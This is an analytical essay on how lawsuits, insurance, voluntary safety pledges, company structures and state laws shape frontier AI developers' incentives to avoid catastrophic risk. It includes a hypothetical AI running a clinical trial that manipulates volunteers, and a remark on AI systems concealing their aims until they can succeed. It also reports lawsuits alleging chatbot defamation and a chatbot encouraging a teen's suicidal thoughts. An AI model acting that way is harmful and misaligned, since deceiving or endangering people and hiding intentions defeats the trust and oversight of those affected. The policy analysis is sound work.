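The first well-known case began in 2022, when Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after his trip, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The company that used the chatbot had to pay, as in Tsoy's main model. A penalty that small gives an airline no reason to redesign its chatbot unless many other passengers make the same claim.

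Outsiders have had a harder time. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and published nothing. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. Walters had also not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage. The ruling makes sense for a falsehood that nobody believed. But if warnings generally protect developers, issuing them is a much cheaper defence than making models more accurate.

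*Wolf River Electric v. Google* concerns a falsehood that people may have believed. Wolf River, a solar company in Minnesota, sued in 2025 because Google's AI-written search summaries contained a statement that the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, not Wolf River. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts, and it has claimed more than $100 million in damages. The case had not come to trial by late 2025. If Wolf River wins, the award could be large enough to influence even Google, at least in how its search product describes small companies.

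Courts have since ruled against Google in two similar disputes. In July 2026 an American judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That ruling lets the case continue without deciding who is right. A German court went further and held Google liable for false claims in its AI summaries. Google is challenging that decision, MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June.

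Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicted that such rulings would make AI search products more cautious, and that the products would stop naming businesses when the available information about them was ambiguous. That would prevent some false accusations, but a small company with an unclear web presence might lose customers because no AI recommends it, which is another cost that the developer doesn't pay.

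The most serious cases concern deaths. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that he misused the product. Other families also sued, and by 1 December 2026 the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). It is still unclear whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible in those cases, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

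Governments can also sue over harms too small or too scattered for private lawsuits. On 14 October 2026, eight US states, including Arizona and Nebraska, announced suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the states had coordinated and used the same lawyers, and that many of their claims resembled those that Meta had settled in August. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

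None of these cases has yet cost a developer anything close to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic paid over pirated books. Copyright holders could identify their books and use a legal rule that set damages for each one. A family that blames a chatbot for a death has to prove in court that the product was defective and caused the death. Developers still have a reason to act before the verdicts, because a single unfavourable precedent could cost a company facing 33 similar claims a great deal.

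### When the harm is larger than the company

A court cannot collect more than a company has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot fully compensate its victims, and the threat of being sued deters such a company too little. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect in studies of liability for environmental damage.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The company can lose at most its entire value, so its own expected loss is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If a precaution would remove the risk for $30 billion, society would gain $70 billion from it, and the company would lose at least $20 billion.

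A developer has even less financial reason to take a precaution that limits the damage without preventing the accident. A shutdown system that reduced the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would be worth $80 billion to society and nothing to the developer, which would be bankrupt either way. Weil made the same point about an accident that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed what a company and its insurers can pay, the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

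The $10 billion is an upper limit. If the victims had to wait five years for a judgment, it would shrink to about $5.9 billion at an annual discount factor of 0.9. The victims could also collect far less than the shareholders lose, because most of a trillion-dollar valuation is expected future profits, which may vanish as soon as the disaster happens, leaving the victims with whatever cash and equipment remain.

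A developer has somewhat more incentive to be careful as it grows, because it has more to lose. A start-up worth $10 billion would expect to lose at most $100 million from the same release, a hundredth of what the trillion-dollar company would. The richest developers should therefore be the most cautious about lawsuits, other things being equal. But a model's capacity for harm may also increase as its developer grows. If the possible damage rises from $10 trillion to $100 trillion while the company's value only doubles, the company would bear a smaller share of the cost.

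### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When a model does a small harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk that the developer took. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages, because the incident revealed that its model deceives people in ways nobody intended, and a more capable model with the same fault might have hidden it until it could do more damage.

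*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the aim is for a company to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm it expects to cause. In the example above, suppose that 1,000 near misses occur for every $10 trillion catastrophe. A court would add $10 billion to the damages for each near miss. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the company could expect ten near misses and $100 billion in punitive damages, which equals society's expected loss. The company would then pay $30 billion for the precaution without anyone forcing it to.

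This depends heavily on how often near misses occur. If there are only ten per catastrophe, punitive damages for each must be $1 trillion, the company's whole value, and with fewer than ten no court could collect enough. Weil acknowledged this limit and suggested that if near misses turn out to be rare, society might need to require government approval of models, as it does for new drugs. They may well be rare for the most dangerous failures, because an AI system that conceals its aims until it can succeed would not cause a smaller harm first that someone could sue over.

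Trout (2024) raised further objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. American courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small harms that reliably indicate a larger risk may be hard to find. Judges and juries would have to estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster, and two juries might reach very different estimates. A developer facing such unpredictable penalties might decide that its money is better spent on good lawyers than on safety research.

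Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of the large ones. For example, the developer of the clinical-trial system could train it never to manipulate volunteers but leave its general willingness to deceive unchanged. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* replies that punitive damages should depend mainly on how much a developer's efforts to prevent the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. In theory, that would give developers the right incentive, but courts would need another estimate that researchers cannot currently supply.

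Others would give lawsuits a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he believes that developers understand their models better than any regulator does and that liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Harvard College (2026), where he spoke about his plan, reported that by February 2026 it also included compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

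In a 2024 letter about a proposed California safety law, Anthropic took a middle position, supporting holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes if their safety plans had fallen short of best practice. Weil answered that best practice may not be good enough while the field's main problems are unsolved, and that nobody can sue after human extinction. He also listed problems his own proposal would not solve. For instance, nobody could sue over the general effects of misinformation, and liability gives a developer too little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals can use for free.

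### What insurers will cover

Insurance could cover some of the harm a company cannot pay for itself. A developer with $10 billion of its own and $40 billion of cover can compensate victims for five times as much harm as it could alone. If taking precautions lowers its premium, it also has a reason to take them before anything goes wrong. But insurance weakens the developer's reason to be careful if the premium stays the same either way, because the insurer pays for its carelessness.

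In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and AIG, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and interest in such exclusions was still growing in July, according to Claims Journal. By contrast, Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB have begun to sell liability cover specifically for AI, according to *Acting with AI* (2026). Businesses may therefore have to buy separate policies for AI, at prices that reflect the risk.

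A larger difficulty is that one fault can harm thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer that covers 10,000 bakeries, each with a 1% yearly chance of a fire that costs $1 million, can expect about 100 fires a year and will almost never have more than 130, so $130 million is enough to pay the claims. If it instead covers 10,000 companies that all use the same AI model, and the model has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that costs each company $1 million, the average yearly loss is still $100 million, but in a year when the fault occurs the insurer owes $10 billion. Bengio and colleagues warned that many industries depend on the same few models, and that even models from different developers may share weaknesses.

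Nolan reported that in October 2026 Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer could cover, and possibly more than the whole insurance industry could. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company also said its current policy might not provide "sufficient coverage". The warning is one of many in the prospectus and is not evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But it confirms that insurance would not solve the problem of the trillion-dollar company, because the victims would still bear the uninsured part of the loss.

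Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. A worst-case disaster would cost much more. Sellers also notes that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses whatever the amount. These contracts can make a developer pay for losses without a negligence lawsuit, which should make it more careful about the losses they cover. People who have no contract with the developer get no such promise.

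A developer has little reason to insure against damages that it could never pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore concludes that governments would have to make the insurance compulsory. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended compulsory insurance for frontier developers, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes and serious near misses, but only up to a limit, and nobody else would be liable. Trout expected insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and even lobby for stricter regulation to avoid large claims. AI insurers would have far less data than car insurers, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

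Weil objects to the nuclear model because a cap on liability removes the reason to prevent harm above the cap. Trout's answer for the largest risks is to have the government act as the insurer. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay a fee in advance, based on its estimated risk. Under the old American scheme for nuclear plants, the fee depended on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more safely didn't lower it. To avoid this, Trout would survey experts about the likelihood of particular disasters and reward them for answers that turn out to be more common than the other respondents predicted. In theory, honesty is then each expert's best strategy, as long as most of the others are honest too.

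Developers would take part in the survey, although they would gain by understating the risk, so Trout suggested ignoring each company's own estimate when setting its fee. The fees could then pay for safety research, with the government adding more to projects that several developers support. Trout acknowledged that not even a government could compensate anyone for human extinction, but the government could collect the fee before each training run, while the developer still had the money to pay.

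## Promises and company structures meant to protect the long term

If the government collects a fee before a training run, the developer cannot back out later. Frontier developers mostly make public promises instead, and some have adopted unusual company structures that are supposed to make them keep those promises.

A company can sincerely prefer caution today and stop preferring it once caution becomes expensive, which economists call a commitment problem. Suppose a start-up that earns $1 million a week promises to hold back any model it cannot make safe. A ten-week delay might cost it $10 million. If it earns $1 billion a week three years later, the same delay could cost $10 billion, and by then it may have investors and directors who never made the promise. The company's leaders may also honestly find evidence of danger less convincing when accepting it would cost the company billions.

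A company's promise is binding when somebody else can see a breach, has the power to act on it and does not lose by acting. A mortgage meets these conditions because the bank notices a missed payment, can take the house and recovers its money by doing so. Ulysses's plan in Homer's Odyssey met similar conditions. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song made sailors steer onto the rocks, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship had passed. The plan worked because the crew could see him struggling, controlled the ropes and, with wax in their ears, had no wish to hit the rocks.

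### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The best-known promise of this kind in AI is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) published in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of someone causing a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without help. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models were advancing faster than its safeguards. It also promised to test for dangerous abilities every three months and after each fourfold increase in effective computing power, with a safety margin to give early warning.

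In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep access to the existing models. It added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did, since that reasoning leads to a race to the bottom.

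However, Anthropic could change the policy. Anthropic's board had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, and the company had to publish the new text before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be small, and foresaw loosening the rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. Later versions had a wider exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections.

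Outsiders were also unlikely to notice a breach, since Anthropic ran the tests and decided what to publish. In October 2024 it reported several lapses, according to the policy's version history by Anthropic (2026). One round of tests was three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These faults were minor and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but the public learned of them only because the company chose to disclose them. The directors who could have enforced the pledge could also rewrite it, and they ran a company that would lose revenue from a pause.

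The pledge still seems to have had an effect. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway, but with a written requirement, engineers know what has to be ready before a launch. None of this tested whether the company would keep the promise at a high cost.

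### Why Anthropic withdrew it

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

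Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it had not seemed sensible to make "unilateral commitments ... if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

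Anthropic gave two further reasons. The first was that its tests had become inconclusive. Models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The second was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

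Critics objected that a safety pledge has to hold even when rivals are careless. In the *TIME* article, Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, warned that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument is strong if a pause would not influence anyone else. But a pause by a leading developer might alarm governments or embarrass rivals, as the company had hoped in 2023. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic changed its policy because it had learned more or because pausing had become so expensive, since both explanations fit what it did. A binding promise would have prevented this doubt, because it would have held even if the company found a persuasive reason to break it.

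Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic for the change. Its revenue run rate kept climbing through the spring, and most buyers had no reason to cancel a useful coding tool over a clause about future models. Employees may care more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits join because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates tell them this. Staff who joined for that reason could also leave over a broken promise, though many of them own shares that would lose value in a long pause.

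### What the policy promises now

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more demanding list it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, defined as those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

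A developer gives up the least by delaying in these two situations, because it either has a long lead or has rivals who are all being careful too. The policy requires no delay when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic would answer that a delay would do the least good then. Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. The definition may soon matter, because Anthropic has warned investors that it could imminently reach its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

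Anthropic now gives outsiders more information than before. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must have outside experts review any report that covers highly capable models and leaves out important details. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their criticism. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Employees' access has narrowed somewhat. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but under version 3.4 at least 200 employees receive them and the rest get a lightly redacted copy.

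The company also publishes safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". Some are specific enough to check. One was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a deadline of 1 January 2027 and records that the company met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system's results with those from several months of bounties. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had set the deadline and the standard of comparison in advance.

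Stopping a model is still mostly up to Anthropic's managers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. But if their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals create anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This lets the trustees veto an excuse that Anthropic rejected in 2023. However, their veto is weakened because the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, including this rule. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, though most of the changes were small and some made it stricter. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

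Anthropic remains free to be more careful than it has promised. In version 3.4 it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that at the end of November 2026 the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. No rule required the delay, so skipping it would not have been a breach, and no outsider can make the company complete it. Amodei described such steps as voluntary and hopes to "formalize" them over time.

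### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI added an exception to its safety policy in April 2025. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

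A careless rival would set a low standard for comparison. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's stop 80. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 85 and still stop more attempts than the rival. It might reason that this adds almost no risk, since the people it no longer stops could have used the rival's model anyway. A third developer could do the same. Each decision could look harmless on its own, but would-be attackers would have three lenient models to choose from instead of one. If the first rival later repaired its safeguards, the other two companies would still let 15 of every 100 attempts through.

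The public announcement would let outsiders see the change, whereas they might miss a quiet exception, but they could not overturn it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI kept its requirements but reserved the right to relax them, while Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge and promised delay only in stated circumstances. In both companies, executives who want to release a model help decide how dangerous their competitors are.

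### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

A company's ownership might hold it to its purpose even when the company can rewrite its policies. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This requirement mainly protects directors who choose caution, because they can defend an expensive delay as part of their duty.

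The structure does much less to force caution on directors who do not want it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so a pensioner defrauded with the help of a model cannot. The shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Going public made it far easier to sue Anthropic on these grounds. At its first day's closing price, about 20,600 shares would be enough, while 2% of the company would have cost at least $26 billion.

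A shareholder lawsuit would still be hard to win, because directors fulfil the duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Most shareholders would also lose money if the lawsuit delayed a profitable model, but a charity could buy $2 million of shares in order to sue and would not mind that loss.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives people with no financial interest in the company a way to hold it to its purpose. Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They hold a special class of shares that pays them nothing but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. If managers abandoned the company's purpose, the trustees could replace most of the directors who supervise those managers without losing money themselves.

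Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. All other shareholders together cannot outvote them, so impatient investors cannot use those votes to force the founders to end a costly delay. If the founders became reckless, the same share would also protect them from shareholders who wanted more caution.

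The Trust's power also has limits. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. The structure Anthropic first described in 2023 already let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is a weaker safeguard against the founders if they need only their employees' support to overrule it, particularly when those employees hold valuable stock.

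The trustees must also recognise a problem in time and be willing to replace directors over it, a drastic response to one doubtful release. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good body for governing a company but not for AI safety. So far, the Trust has not publicly blocked a major decision. According to Slashdot, the board voted unanimously to remove the pause pledge, and its members included directors the Trust had chosen, such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. Those directors may simply have found the argument about rivals convincing.

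### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's history shows why formal power over a board may not be enough. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many of these employees had shares that they were about to have a chance to sell. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The episode shows that directors can lose control of a company by using their powers over it. It doesn't show that staff would defend a dangerous release, because the board had not accused Altman of a particular safety failure.

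When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation appoints and can remove all the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's Trust chooses only a majority. But unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation has a large financial interest in the company. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time and is meant to fund its charitable work, so a long pause would reduce what it can give away.

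Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose the reorganisation if OpenAI met several conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The foundation and the company had almost identical boards at first, so Jennings required the foundation to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board.

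These terms also give OpenAI an enforcer with no shares in the company. State attorneys general supervise charities, and those of Delaware and California can go to court if the foundation neglects its mission. No comparable agreement with a public official backs Anthropic's Trust. But an attorney general still has to learn that something is wrong, and may be reluctant to challenge one of the country's most valuable companies, especially in California, where OpenAI is based and pays a good deal of tax.

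### When a published promise becomes a legal duty

Voluntary safety policies have helped shape the law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about following it.

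New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It requires them to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fines alone would hardly deter it. An official finding that a company had broken its safety rules could do more harm, because customers would hear about it and people suing the company could cite it.

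A developer can still change the promise. Under SB 53, it must publish any significant change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's permission. Anthropic meets the legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore be harder to enforce. These laws would have required Anthropic to explain why it withdrew its pause pledge, which it did anyway, but would not have prevented the withdrawal.

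Illinois goes further in letting outsiders detect a breach. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits' effect will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that normally hired their own pollution auditors. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by the factories to report an illegal level of pollution as legal, and the factories they audited then polluted less. An AI auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract would have the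 same reason to overlook a fault as an auditor hired by a factory.

The Federal Trade Commission already has the power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can act without a new law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. An investigation does not mean either company broke a promise.

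Such a case eventually cost Facebook $5 billion. The commission accused the company of breaking its privacy promises, and Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting an order about its future conduct. It paid the $5 billion after the commission found that it had violated that order. A developer under a similar order about safety could no longer escape a commitment by editing its website.

If regulators punish broken promises without requiring specific ones, companies will have a reason to promise less. "We aim to improve our safeguards" is easier to defend legally than "we will not train a model until they are ready". Anthropic's move from commitments to goals gives it this advantage, whatever its motive. The state laws limit the problem by requiring every large developer to publish a framework, though a vague one may be enough to comply.

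Amodei now wants Congress to impose stricter rules on the whole industry. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Amodei would let a federal centre decide when developers must pause training. Its officials could stop a model without losing revenue, provided the centre had enough information and could resist political pressure. Anthropic would also give up less under such a law than by acting alone, since its rivals would have to stop too. Amodei also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to Nolan.

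## What self-preservation asks of a single developer

Suppose a developer is about to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and no rival is close enough to overtake it, so its leaders can take as long as they like. If the system killed everyone, no court or customer could punish them, but they and their families would be dead too. According to the self-preservation argument, they will therefore not run a serious risk of this happening.

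Self-preservation will lead a developer to hold back only if they believe in the danger, judge its size roughly correctly, and want to stay alive more than they want anything AI could give them. Their caution will protect other people only to the extent that those people's interests match their own.

### What developers believe

Many people at these companies believe in the danger. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan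 for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Some people took Hubinger's post for advertising because it came weeks before Anthropic's share offering. Coxon, at least, had little to gain, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

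Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In another interview, he gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *Making Sense of the Death Race* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), an online supplement to their book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, quotes that remark. Nolan described the same range as Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity, which overstates what Amodei said. Most people could survive a catastrophe on that scale, so his figure is not an estimate of his own chance of dying.

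Nobody knows how accurate such estimates are. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cited, the typical answer for extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so developers can't calculate its risk the way a bridge engineer calculates the chance of a collapse, from tested materials and thousands of earlier bridges. If the true risk is 30% and a company's leaders think it is 3%, their wish to stay alive will not stop them from building one.

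### How large a risk is worth taking

Few people value survival above everything else. They drive to concerts and climb mountains, and accept a small chance of dying for something they enjoy. A leader who cares only about his own life should therefore go ahead if

(1 − *p*) × value of life with AI > value of life without it,

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that kills him, and being dead counts as zero. The largest acceptable risk is then

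1 − (value of life without AI) / (value of life with AI).

If a developer expects AI to make the rest of his life 25% more valuable, he should accept a risk of death of up to 20%. If he expects it to make the rest of his life twice as valuable, he should accept up to 50%.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) estimates how much more valuable AI could make life. In its main example, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone on the day it starts. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to her if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

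Take γ = 2. Jones started from the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's average, a year of life is then worth 7 − 1/*c*. That is 6 for the average person, 6.5 for someone twice as rich and 6.9 for someone ten times as rich, and no amount of money brings it to 7. Jones also assumed that people discount the future by 1% a year and have a 1% chance of dying each year, so each year counts about 2% less than the one before. Added up over the whole future, life without AI is worth

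7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

years of today's consumption, and life with AI is worth

7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7.

Growth five times as fast makes life only about 5% more valuable, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9% (1 − 325/341.7).

If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the result changes dramatically. Each year then counts only 1.5% less than the one before, and life with AI is worth

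7 / 0.015 − 1 / (0.015 + 0.10) = 458.

The largest acceptable risk rises to 29%. Jones was calculating for a whole society, but the sums are the same for one person with these rates. His limits for other cases range from about 2% to 95%:

| How fast extra wealth loses value | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
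| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| Very fast (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

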